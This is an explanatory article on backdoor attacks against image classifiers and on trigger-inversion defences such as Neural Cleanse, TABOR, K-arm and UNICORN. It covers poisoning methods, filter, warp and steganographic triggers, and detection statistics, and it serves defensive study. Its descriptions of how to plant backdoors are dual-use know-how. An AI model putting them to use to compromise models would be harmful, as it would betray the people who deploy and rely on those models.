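# Backdoor triggers outside pixel space, and the search for them with invertible transformations

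## What a backdoor trigger is and what inverting it means

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input carries a particular cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Backdoors are sometimes called trojans. In trigger inversion, a defender who has never seen an input with the trigger tries to reconstruct it from the model and a few ordinary inputs. The models here are image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

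Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks, correctly labels a photograph of a frog. When a yellow square, three pixels by three, is added to the top right corner, the label changes to "truck". A ship with the same square is also labelled "truck". The square covers only 9 of the 1,024 pixels, and a person would still see a frog in the first picture. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) used this patch as the trigger in some of their test models and chose the target class at random for each one.

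### The two conditions, and how to measure them

Write M for the model, x for a clean image and y for its correct label. The trigger function F turns a clean image into one that activates the backdoor; in the example, F paints the square. The target label is the class that the attacker wants for triggered images, here "truck". A backdoored model satisfies two conditions for clean images of the other classes:

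M(x) = y

M(F(x)) = target label

The first keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second makes it useful to the attacker. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) defines F only as a function from images to images, so it could apply a colour filter to the whole picture or add a square in the corner.

The two equations are not enough on their own, because an F that replaced the frog with a photograph of a truck would satisfy the second condition even on a model with no backdoor. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues therefore also require that the trigger leave the image's true label unchanged and that the original and transformed images look alike.

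No real model meets the conditions on every image, so researchers report two percentages. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines benign accuracy as the model's accuracy on clean test images, and attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. Turner and colleagues exclude images whose correct label is already the target when they calculate ASR. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are trucks, so if the target were "truck" and those images were included, a trigger that did nothing would have an ASR of about 10% on an accurate clean model.

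The first backdoor attack on deep networks, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gives an idea of typical values. Their honestly trained traffic-sign detector had an average accuracy of 90.0%. The version with a backdoor for a yellow square reached 89.3% on clean images and labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it; the model returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. An ordinary accuracy check misses all this, because the images in a validation set carry no trigger. (The average does conceal a drop on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user with no honest model to compare against would hardly find that suspicious.)

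### How a backdoor gets into a model

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes a fraction of the training images, applies F to them, changes their labels to the target label and puts them back into the set. A model trained on this set in the normal way learns the backdoor too, because "yellow square means truck" is a regularity in the data like any other. The *UNICORN* experiments poisoned 5% of the training images for the yellow patch, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 of 50,000. Checking labels by eye does not always expose the poisoned images. Turner et al. studied attacks in which every poisoned image looks correctly labelled to a human.

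The other route is a tampered model from a supplier. Gu and his co-authors describe users who send a network design and a dataset to an outside firm and get trained weights back, and users who download a trained model from a public repository and adapt it to a new task. The supplier can poison the data privately, alter the training procedure or set the weights by hand. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) add in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that an attacker can also build the backdoor into the architecture, for instance through a malicious activation function. Adapting the model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

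What the defender can do depends on the route. Li and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| What comes from outside | What the attacker can change | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data | Data, training, model, handling of inputs |
| Training platform | The data and the training procedure | The trained model, handling of inputs |
| Finished model | Data, training and model | Handling of inputs, and the model if the supplier hands over its files |

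When a defender trains a model on outside data, the 2,500 stamped pictures are somewhere in the training set, and a good enough filter might pick them out. If the model arrives already tampered with, the defender doesn't have those pictures and can examine only the model. Even a user who provided the dataset for an outsourced training run has only the clean original, because the poisoned copy never left the model supplier's machines.

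### The defender's position

Trigger inversion addresses this second situation, though it works just as well on a model trained on poisoned data. Many organisations take models from vendors or open repositories and never see the training data, so TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on inspecting models after training. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, to test detection methods. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues judge that inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, though it required a lot of computation.

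The defender has full access to the model's weights, so they can compute gradients as well as run the model. Gradients show how much the score for "truck", say, would rise if any one number in the input changed slightly, and a search can use them to raise that score by changing the input. The defender also has a small set of clean samples, which are correctly labelled images without a trigger. *UNICORN* assumes ten per class by default, or 100 images for CIFAR-10, and describes this as common practice. However, one of the works it cites for the practice, *Neural Cleanse* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, ran its search on the full training set.

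The defender has no triggered image and does not know the target label. Because the label is unknown, the defender usually tries each one in turn, looking for a trigger function that makes the model assign that label to clean samples from the other classes. CIFAR-10 takes ten such searches, each with 90 images from the other nine classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. The survey also notes that this procedure assumes the trigger works on images of any class. An attacker can violate that assumption, for example with a trigger that affects only one source class, and the defender then has to search over pairs of classes.

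Far too many functions pass the test, including one that replaces every image with a picture of a truck. Any inversion method therefore has to restrict F to a family of functions or impose extra requirements on it. The earliest and simplest family consists of functions that add a small fixed patch of pixels to an image.

Filtering the training data removes suspicious images before a model can learn from them, but it requires access to that data. Screening at run time checks each incoming image, so it can catch a trigger only once an attacker uses it. Inversion runs on the trained model before deployment.

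### A hidden layer as a vector

With the weights in hand, the defender can also read everything the network computes between input and output. A 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. In the simplest notation, which Gu and his co-authors also use apart from the symbol for the last step, layer i computes

aᵢ = σ(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), with a₀ = x.

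The weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ stay fixed after training, and σ acts on each entry separately, often by replacing negative values with zero. Each entry of aᵢ is the activation of one neuron in the layer. In the handwritten-digit network from *BadNets*, 784 pixel values become 9,216 activations in the first layer, 512 in a later one and finally ten scores, one per digit. A convolutional layer arranges its activations as a stack of small grids, but the stack can also be read as one long list.

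Cutting the network M at a hidden layer gives a first part h and a second part g, so that M(x) = g(h(x)). The vector h(x) holds the internal features of the image x at that layer. *UNICORN* cuts the network at the last convolutional layer by default.

Because h(x) is a vector, we can subtract the features of one image from those of another and measure how far they differ in a given direction. Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with activations (0.8, 0.1, 0) for the clean frog and (0.8, 0.1, 5) for the frog with the yellow square. The difference, (0, 0, 5), lies entirely along the third axis. For a direction u of length one, the projection of the features onto u is the dot product h(x)·u. With u = (0, 0, 1), the projection is 0 for the clean frog and 5 for the triggered one, which is enough to distinguish the two images.

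Real networks are messier, but a trigger's effect can still be concentrated in a few neurons. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign model, Gu and his co-authors found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, while the others hardly reacted to it. *Neural Cleanse* examined a different traffic-sign classifier and identified the 1% of neurons in its second-to-last layer that the trigger affected most. Their average activation was 42.86 on clean images and 304.05 on triggered ones. These neurons were enough to carry the backdoor, since the attack still worked when all the others were set to zero.

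### What a recovered trigger is good for

A recovered trigger is a reason to flag the model, because a single modification should not send nearly every image to the same label. That label is also the likely target of the attack. To check that the modification does not merely fit the images used in the search, researchers apply it to new images and measure its success rate, called ASR-Inv. A high ASR-Inv does not prove that someone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI, partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a trained model that nobody has tampered with. A patch optimised this way can behave much like a planted trigger.

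If the defender wants to keep the model, perhaps because there is no other supplier or the original training data are unavailable, they can use the recovered trigger to retrain it. The defender applies the trigger to some of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains a little further, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues did this for a single pass over a tenth of the training data, with the trigger on a fifth of those images. On the traffic-sign classifier, the ASR of the attacker's own trigger fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, while benign accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Retraining with clean images only left the ASR at 95.69%, so nearly all of the drop came from using the recovered trigger. However, a tenth of that training set is about 3,500 images, while a defender with ten images per class would have only 430.

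The recovered trigger can also be used to filter out triggered images. The same group measured how strongly it activated the 1% of neurons most sensitive to it, and rejected any input that activated them about as strongly. With the threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter let through fewer than 1.63% of the triggered images on each of four models with *BadNets*-style backdoors. On two face-recognition models with another kind of backdoor, where the recovered trigger looked quite unlike the planted one, it let through 4.3% and 28.5%.

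A defender can also try to remove a backdoor by switching off the neurons that the recovered trigger excites most. On one of the face-recognition models, switching off 30% of the neurons in the layer cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining the model instead cut the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also warns that removal becomes much less effective when the recovered trigger is inconsistent with the planted one.

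## How a pixel-space search looks for a trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is the best-known search over small fixed patches, and most inversion methods of the next few years reuse its description of a trigger. It assumes that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target label. Making a clean classifier label every frog, ship and horse a "truck" takes large changes to the images, but if the classifier has a backdoor for a yellow square, changing nine pixels is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that sends images of every other class to a given label. It repeats this for every label, then checks whether one is much easier to reach than the rest.

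### The mask and the pattern

Two arrays describe the trigger. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern t holds a colour for each position. The triggered image is

F(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. For the yellow square, m is 1 at nine positions in the top right corner and 0 at the other 1,015. The pattern is yellow at those nine positions, and its values elsewhere have no effect.

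A fractional mask value m mixes the pixel's colour with the pattern's. If a pixel has red, green and blue values of (200, 100, 40), the pattern's values there are (255, 255, 0) and m is 0.5, the result is (227.5, 177.5, 20). Earlier attacks used only mask values of 0 and 1, but gradient descent requires quantities that can change in small steps, so Wang and his co-authors also allowed the values in between.

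The three colour channels of a pixel share one mask value, m, so a search can't apply the pattern to red alone. Any m above zero also pulls green and blue towards the pattern. For a 32 by 32 image, the search sets 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

Neural Cleanse measures the size of a trigger by the sum of its mask values, written |m|. The yellow square has size 9. A faint change to 90 pixels, with m = 0.1 at each, also has size 9, so a "small" trigger can still change a large part of the picture.

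### The search for one label

For a candidate label c, the search looks for the m and t that minimise

ℓ(M(F(x)), c) + λ|m|

over the clean samples. Here M returns a probability for every class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability for c. It is about 4.6 when the model gives "truck" a probability of 1% and about 0.01 when the probability is 99%. The number λ sets the price of a larger mask. One run goes as follows:

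1. Pick a candidate label and some starting values for m and t.
2. Apply the current mask and pattern to a batch of clean samples and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of m and t, and move each entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.
4. Check how many samples now get the candidate label, adjust λ, and return to step 2 until the values settle.

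Step 4 adjusts λ because a fixed value is hard to choose. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks to nothing and no label changes. If it is too low, the search can paint something like a whole truck over every image. Wang and colleagues varied λ during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images reached the candidate label, and found that the exact percentage had little effect on detection. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule of this kind for its own penalties, multiplying the weights by a fixed factor when the success rate reaches a threshold and dividing by it otherwise.

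Running the search for every label is quick with ten classes, but one face-recognition model in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments had 1,283 labels, and a full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, at 14.6 seconds per label. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten iterations and the rest of the run mostly fine-tunes the trigger. They therefore stopped all runs early and finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks, plus 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and hardly changed the backdoored label's score (3.92 instead of 3.91).

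### Deciding whether a mask is suspiciously small

The search always returns something, including on a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for the resulting list of mask sizes. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label counts as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives one index for a whole model, the index of its smallest mask.

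Suppose ten runs on a CIFAR-10 model, one per label, return masks of size 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104 and 22. The median is 100. The distances from it are 5, 2, 2, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 78, and their median is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives about 5.19. The last label is 78 below the median, so its index is 78 / 5.19, or about 15, and the defender flags the model. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same label would score only about 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

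If the 22 were 92 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, the index would fall to 8 / 5.19, or about 1.5, and the model would pass whether or not that label has a backdoor. A mask of 89 would score 2.1 and fail. So whether a mask counts as small depends on how closely the other nine sizes agree. The threshold also comes from the normal distribution, although mask sizes can't be negative and their distribution is lopsided. Wang and his co-authors acknowledge this and cite later work that found the MAD usable on asymmetric data.

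In their experiments, the rule separated six backdoored models, all with an index above 3, from six clean counterparts, all below 2. It also separated them when the search used half of the test images instead of the training set, which for the smallest dataset meant 325 photographs of 65 people. Finding the right label was a little harder. In the model with 1,283 labels, the rule flagged the true target and 23 others.

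The recovered masks were all smaller than the planted ones:

| Model | Size of planted mask | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square built around chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark built around chosen neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The planted trigger is itself a candidate solution to the objective, and the penalty on |m| removes unnecessary pixels. In the first four models, the recovered patch appeared where the attacker had put the white square, but in the last two it appeared elsewhere. The attacker had designed the triggers for those two models to excite particular neurons, and much smaller patterns worked as well.

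### What the method takes for granted

The formula and the decision rule together rest on four premises.

1. The trigger is the same on every image. Neither m nor t depends on x, so the search can only find a change that works on frogs and ships alike without adapting to them.
2. The trigger is small. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels. Beyond 14 by 14, about 19% of the image, the recovered mask was no longer clearly smaller than those of the other labels, and the index dropped below 2. The limit varies between models. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 faces, where reaching a label without a backdoor takes a larger change.
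3. The trigger overwrites the image at fixed pixels, or adds something to it there. The formula covers overwriting exactly and addition only roughly. With m = 0.1 and a white pattern, a black pixel gains 25.5 on a scale of 255, but a nearly white one gains almost nothing.
4. Labels without a backdoor have no equally small trigger. The index compares labels within one model, so most of them have to be clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels, the index stopped working.

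In that last experiment, only the decision rule failed. The search still recovered the right trigger for each backdoored label, and a person could have recognised the triggers in the masks. The rule can also wrongly flag a clean model, since clean models sometimes contain small triggers of their own.

One run also returns only one trigger. Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers for the same traffic-sign label, at the corners, edges and centre of the image. The first scan found one of them. After three rounds of scanning and retraining, all nine had success rates below 5%.

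### What changed between 2019 and 2022

Most of the methods that followed still searched for a small, fixed change to pixels, but aimed to find it more reliably or more quickly. ABS (artificial brain stimulation), which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, sets the activations of individual neurons to different values and measures how the output changes. According to *UNICORN*, certain compromised neurons greatly raise the probability of the target label when their activation lies in a narrow range. ABS uses these neurons to guide its search for a trigger, but still represents the trigger with a mask and a pattern.

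*TABOR* changes the objective. Guo and colleagues ran the basic search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier and looked at the wrong answers. Some masks were very large or consisted of scattered specks. Others were compact but covered the sign itself. Even correct answers often spread beyond the planted patch. They added a penalty for each fault:

- For size, the penalty adds up the mask values and their squares, together with any leftover pattern outside the mask.
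- For scatter, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask entries, and does the same for the leftover pattern.
- For covering the object, they blank out the masked region and penalise the search if the model no longer gives the correct label. A patch over the middle of a stop sign fails this test, while one in the corner passes.
- For excess pixels, they show the model the trigger alone, without the image, and penalise the search if the answer is not the candidate label.

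Guo and colleagues kept the MAD but applied it to a new score instead of |m|. The score combines the trigger's area, raggedness and success rate with the results of the last two tests. Their approach assumes more about the trigger than Neural Cleanse does. They consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, arguing that attackers usually prefer simple triggers and that a patch in the middle could hide the object from a human too.

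*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) deals with scattered masks more directly. It uses persistent homology, a way of tracking the connected pieces of a shape. As a threshold drops through the mask values from 1 to 0, islands of pixels appear and later merge, and the method records how long each one stays separate. A penalty based on this record pushes the search towards masks with fewer pieces. The method also runs the search several times and rewards triggers that differ from those already found, which improves the chance of finding the planted one when the target label is unknown. According to Reese and colleagues, removing either addition made detection worse.

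*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), by Shen, Liu and colleagues, aims to reduce the computing time needed to scan every label. The method, usually called K-arm, is named after the problem of a gambler dividing a limited number of pulls among K slot machines. Here each label is a machine and each pull is a short stretch of optimisation. Labels whose masks shrink quickly get more of the computing time, so the method doesn't have to finish every run. It still optimises the *Neural Cleanse* objective for each label.

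Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) removed the mask in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. They trace many failures of the older search to the product m ⊙ t. A small change in t has an effect proportional to m, and a small change in m has an effect proportional to t − x. The gradient therefore gives little information about which colour would work where the mask is nearly zero, or about whether to raise the mask where the pattern is close to the image's own colour. The search can settle on a poor compromise, typically a faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels.

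Their replacement adds to each colour value and subtracts from it directly:

F(x) = clip(x + 255·s(p) − 255·s(n)), with s(b) = ½(tanh(b) + 1)

The variables p and n control how much a pixel value increases and decreases, and "clip" keeps the result in the valid range. The function s rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. When p and n are both very negative, the pixel doesn't change, and it tends to stay that way because small adjustments to p and n have almost no effect. A single tanh running from −1 to 1 would be steepest at "no change", so the search would rarely settle there. The penalty is the sum, over all pixels, of the largest change in any of the three colour channels.

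For one pair of classes in a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a trigger of 725 pixels with a success rate of 66%, while the new search found one of 39 pixels with a success rate of 83%. On eight class pairs from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the Neural Cleanse triggers changed more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and worked on an average of 42% of new images. The new triggers changed fewer than 900 pixels and worked on an average of 62%. Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values rather than the number of pixels it changes, so the pixel counts slightly exaggerate the gap, but the success rates do not.

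Detection improved less. When Tao and colleagues used their search in K-arm to scan 300 models from the TrojAI competition, accuracy rose by 2% from close to 90%. The patches in those models could appear anywhere in the image. A method that looks for a patch in one fixed position can still find such a backdoor, because the patch sets it off at any position.

### How well these methods find patches

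*UNICORN* compared four of these methods in 2023 on the same CIFAR-10 task. Its authors trained 20 clean models and 20 with a backdoor for the yellow 3 by 3 patch, all with the ResNet18 architecture, a widely used image network. They also measured ASR-Inv for patch triggers on this architecture:

| Method | Backdoored models flagged, of 20 | Clean models flagged, of 20 | Accuracy | ASR-Inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
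| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 1 | 95.0% | 92.40% |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 100.0% | 89.47% |
| TABOR | 20 | 3 | 92.5% | 94.57% |
| Hu and colleagues | 18 | 1 | 92.5% | 92.48% |

By 2023, finding a small fixed patch in a small image classifier was close to routine. The ranking within the table is much weaker evidence, because the methods differ by only one to three models, and a scanner that catches 86% of backdoored models would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time. TABOR's penalties are partly meant to prevent false alarms, yet it raised the most. K-arm had the best detection record and the lowest ASR-Inv, which is possible because detection depends mainly on the contrast between labels, and an imperfect trigger can provide enough of it.

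Other authors got worse results from Neural Cleanse on patches. Guo and colleagues report that it fails almost completely when the size, shape and position of the patch vary. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the kind of backdoor it was built to find. The paper also shows a trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" that looks like an actual airplane. The *UNICORN* test would not have revealed much of this, because its patch was always the same size and colour and in the same corner.

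## Triggers that are not fixed pixel patterns

A photo filter can be as effective a trigger as a yellow square. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors that respond to Instagram filters, and the attacks worked 99% of the time without making the models less accurate on clean images. Unlike the square, a filter changes the whole picture, making it yellower or darker, and how much each pixel changes depends on its original colour.

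For a pixel-space trigger, the same mask m and pattern t work on every image, at least approximately. Filters, warps and several other triggers have no such pair, because the change they make depends on the image's content. A mask and a pattern can still describe what one of these triggers does to a single image, since m can be 1 everywhere and t can be the altered image.

Some authors draw the line elsewhere. Liu and colleagues speak of a "feature space" attack when the change in pixel values depends on the input. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, make this a formal definition, in which the difference between F(x) and x must not be constant. Taken literally, that includes the yellow square. Painting yellow over a black pixel raises its red and green values by 255, while painting it over a white pixel only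 lowers the blue value by 255. (Cheng and colleagues do count existing pixel-space attacks as instances of feature-space ones.)

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats a blended picture, (1 − λ)x + λt, as the same trigger on every image because the pattern t is constant, even though the difference it makes, λ(t − x), varies with the image x. Requiring a constant mask and pattern, rather than a constant difference, groups patches with blended pictures and separates both from filters.

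### Filters, styles and makeup

*ABS* uses two filters, Nashville and Gotham. Nashville makes an image yellowish and raises its contrast, while Gotham turns it black and white with high contrast and bluish undertones. *UNICORN* applies three other filters, called 1977, Kelvin and Moon, to the whole image.

Open-source imitations show how such a filter can be built. *CSSgram*, a library for web pages, adjusts the picture's colours and then blends a flat colour or a gradient over it in one of various ways. *pilgram*, a Python library, has 26 filters modelled on *CSSgram*, including 1977, Kelvin and Moon, and simpler operations such as changing the contrast or saturation and adding a sepia tone.

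A contrast change can't be reproduced by adding a fixed pattern, because its effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's original value. If a filter stretches all values by 20% around the midpoint of 127.5, a pixel at 200 rises to 214.5 and one at 60 falls to 46.5, so the same position can get brighter in one photograph and darker in another.

Cheng and colleagues use a more complicated change, called DFST (deep feature space trojan), that makes an ordinary photograph look as if it had been taken at sunset. They make the change with a CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to translate between two sets of pictures without matching pairs. Their sets were 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the classifier's training images from each class. One generator turns ordinary pictures into sunset ones and another turns them back, and training penalises both if an image is different after passing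 through the two. The attacker keeps the first generator and runs an image through it to add the trigger. The trigger function is therefore a neural network, with no short formula for what happens to a given pixel.

Part of the sunset style is a simple color change, though. Cheng and colleagues found that after ordinary data poisoning, a filter that only made images purplish also produced the target label. They added rounds of training to stop the model from relying on this shortcut.

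A change of style can also affect only part of a picture. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) transfers makeup from a reference photograph to someone else's face. Its generator learns to match the colours of the lips, skin and eye shadow to the reference while preserving the person's identity. For training, the attackers choose the most suitable reference for each face from a set. At attack time, they use the one chosen most often. The lipstick goes wherever the lips are, so even with a single reference, the position and size of the change depend on the photograph being altered.

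### Warps and coarser colours

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, distort the image's geometry slightly. They build the distortion once and use it on every image:

1. Place a grid of 4 by 4 control points over the image and give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift, which takes 32 numbers.
2. Rescale these numbers so that their average absolute value equals a chosen strength, 0.5 by default.
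3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to obtain a shift for every pixel.
4. Trim any shift that would reach beyond the edge of the picture.

Each pixel in the new image takes its colour from the shifted position in the old one. If that position lies between pixels, the new colour is a weighted average of the nearest ones. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the old image, the pixel to its right has a value of 140, and the shift is half a pixel to the right. The new value is 120. In a patch of sky where both values are 140, the value stays the same. So the warp is visible mainly at edges and in texture, which are in different places in every photograph.

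Nguyen and Tran found the warp almost invisible with a grid smaller than 6 by 6 and a strength below 0.75. They rejected simpler distortions, such as a change of perspective, because moving the camera also causes them, so a clean photograph could look just like a triggered one. The model responds to one particular warp rather than to warping in general. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on 99.55% of images, but when they added random noise to the shifts, the model still labelled 93.55% of images correctly.

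Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, leave everything in place and reduce the number of available colours. A normal image stores each colour value with 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. They use 5 bits by default, which gives 32. A value v becomes

round(31v / 255) × 255 / 31

The new levels are about 8.2 apart, so no value moves by more than about 4.1. A value of 100 drops to 98.7, while 103 rises to 106.9. The direction and size of the change depend on where the old value lay between two levels. The change has no fixed pattern in brightness, although it looks much more like a patch when the values are written in binary.

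Rounding alone can leave visible artefacts, particularly at low bit depths, so the attack also uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. An area with a constant value of 100 becomes a mixture of 98.7 and 106.9, with roughly one pixel in six at the higher level, so the average stays close to 100. A pixel's new value therefore depends on the pixels around it as well as its own old value.

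### A new trigger for every image

A filter or a warp applies one rule to all images, but an attacker can also use a network to compute a separate trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, combine the trigger with the image x using the same formula as Neural Cleanse, except that the trigger is a function of x. They also require that different images get clearly different triggers and that a trigger made for one image not work on another. In their CIFAR-10 test, the model assigned the target label to 99.32% of images that carried their own trigger. When images carried another image's trigger, the model still classified 88.16% correctly, compared with 94.65% of clean images.

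This kind of trigger can be small. A generator could change nine pixels in the frog picture and nine different ones in the ship picture. Each change would be as small as the yellow square, but the two changes would not share a mask or pattern.

Li, Li and colleagues' attack, usually called ISSBA, hides a message in the image. It borrows from steganography, the practice of concealing information inside ordinary-looking files. An encoder network takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class or a random character, and adds faint noise over the whole image. A decoder network is trained alongside it to recover the string, and the training penalises visible differences from the original image. The noise varies from image to image even though the string is always the same.

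Their definition is less strict than the input-aware attack's. It requires only that any two images carry different triggers, while the input-aware definition also requires that a trigger fail on other images.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) extends this kind of trigger to models deployed in phone apps. Like ISSBA, it uses an encoder and decoder that follow StegaStamp, a system for hiding messages in photographs, and the effect on the image is much the same.

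### UNICORN's four classes

*UNICORN* sorts triggers by the "space" in which the attacker makes the change:

| Class | What the attacker does | Attacks in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Mixes trigger pixels with the image's own | Patch, Blend, SIG |
| Signal | Applies an image-processing filter | 1977, Kelvin, Moon |
| Feature | Adds an abstract feature | WaNet |
| Numerical | Changes how the image is stored as numbers | BppAttack |

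Blend mixes a second picture, such as a cartoon cat, into the image, and SIG adds sinusoidal stripes. Both can change almost every pixel, but they are still pixel-space triggers because the picture and the stripes are the same every time. A trigger's size therefore doesn't determine whether it is in pixel space. Blend triggers can also be small, as when Li, Li and colleagues mixed a 20 by 20 square into one corner of a 224 by 224 image.

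SIG can reasonably be called a pixel-space trigger, although the mask-and-pattern formula can only approximate the stripes it adds to the image. *UNICORN* sets the magnitude of the stripes to 20. If that is on the usual 0-to-255 scale, a mask of about 0.16 everywhere, with a suitable striped pattern, reproduces them exactly on mid-grey. Elsewhere, it also reduces the contrast of the original image by 16%.

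The other boundaries are harder to justify. A filter that fades the image towards grey has the same effect as Blend with a plain grey picture, so it would be a pixel-space trigger even though it came from a photo app. A filter that raises the contrast would not be one, because it would need a negative mask value.

Filters and reduced colour depth belong to separate classes, but dithering aside, both can work by passing each colour value through a fixed curve. The curve is smooth for a contrast filter and a staircase for BppAttack. The staircase merges about eight neighbouring values into one, so the original can't be recovered, whereas a smooth contrast change is reversible apart from rounding and values cut off at either end of the scale.

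The feature class is the vaguest. WaNet's warp only rearranges existing pixels, which Nguyen and Tran give as one reason people overlook it. It is not obvious why a warp should count as an abstract feature when a Kelvin filter does not. DFST presumably belongs in the same class as WaNet, although a simple filter can imitate the purplish cast of its sunset style.

Input-aware triggers and ISSBA do not clearly fit the scheme. *UNICORN* defines a trigger as one mask and one pattern, applied after transforming the image. An input-aware attack uses the pixel formula but changes the trigger for every image. Neither attack is among the eight that *UNICORN* tests.

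The four classes are best understood as groups of attack techniques, which is still a sensible way to organise experiments. But two of the groups contain only one attack each, so *UNICORN*'s results for feature space cover only WaNet, and its results for numerical space cover only BppAttack.

### Three meanings of "feature space"

Researchers also disagree about which triggers to call "feature-space". *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to warps and to triggers produced by generative networks, including DFST, input-aware triggers and ISSBA. Sun and colleagues call their makeup trigger a feature-space attack but list WaNet and ISSBA as pixel-level. *ABS* classifies filters as feature-space triggers, while *UNICORN* classifies them as signal-space triggers. Much of the confusion comes from using "feature" in three different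 senses.

The word "feature" can mean a visible attribute of the image, such as sunset light or lipstick. Such an attribute belongs to the image and doesn't depend on any classifier. Cheng and colleagues use the word this way when they transfer the "features" of sunset photographs to other images.

"Feature" can also mean an activation inside the inspected model. The feature space is then the set of possible values of the activations h(x) at a hidden layer, so it depends on the model and the layer. In this sense, every working backdoor has an effect in feature space. Even the yellow square has to change the activations to change the label.

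Finally, it can refer to the coordinates that an image has after a transformation φ, which may itself be a neural network. The defender chooses or trains φ, and *UNICORN* requires it to have an inverse so that a change made in the new coordinates can be converted back into an image. A classifier's hidden layers are not guaranteed to have an inverse, because they are trained to predict the label and can discard any detail that doesn't help.

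The two meanings of "feature space" often occur side by side. In the abstract of *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues write that "both input-space and feature-space Trojans are associated with feature space hyperplanes". The first "feature-space" describes what the attacker did to the image, and the second refers to activations in the model. Sun and colleagues also use both meanings. Their trigger, a makeup style, is a feature of the face, but the feature space in which they try to keep triggered and clean images from forming separate clusters is the model's representation of those faces.

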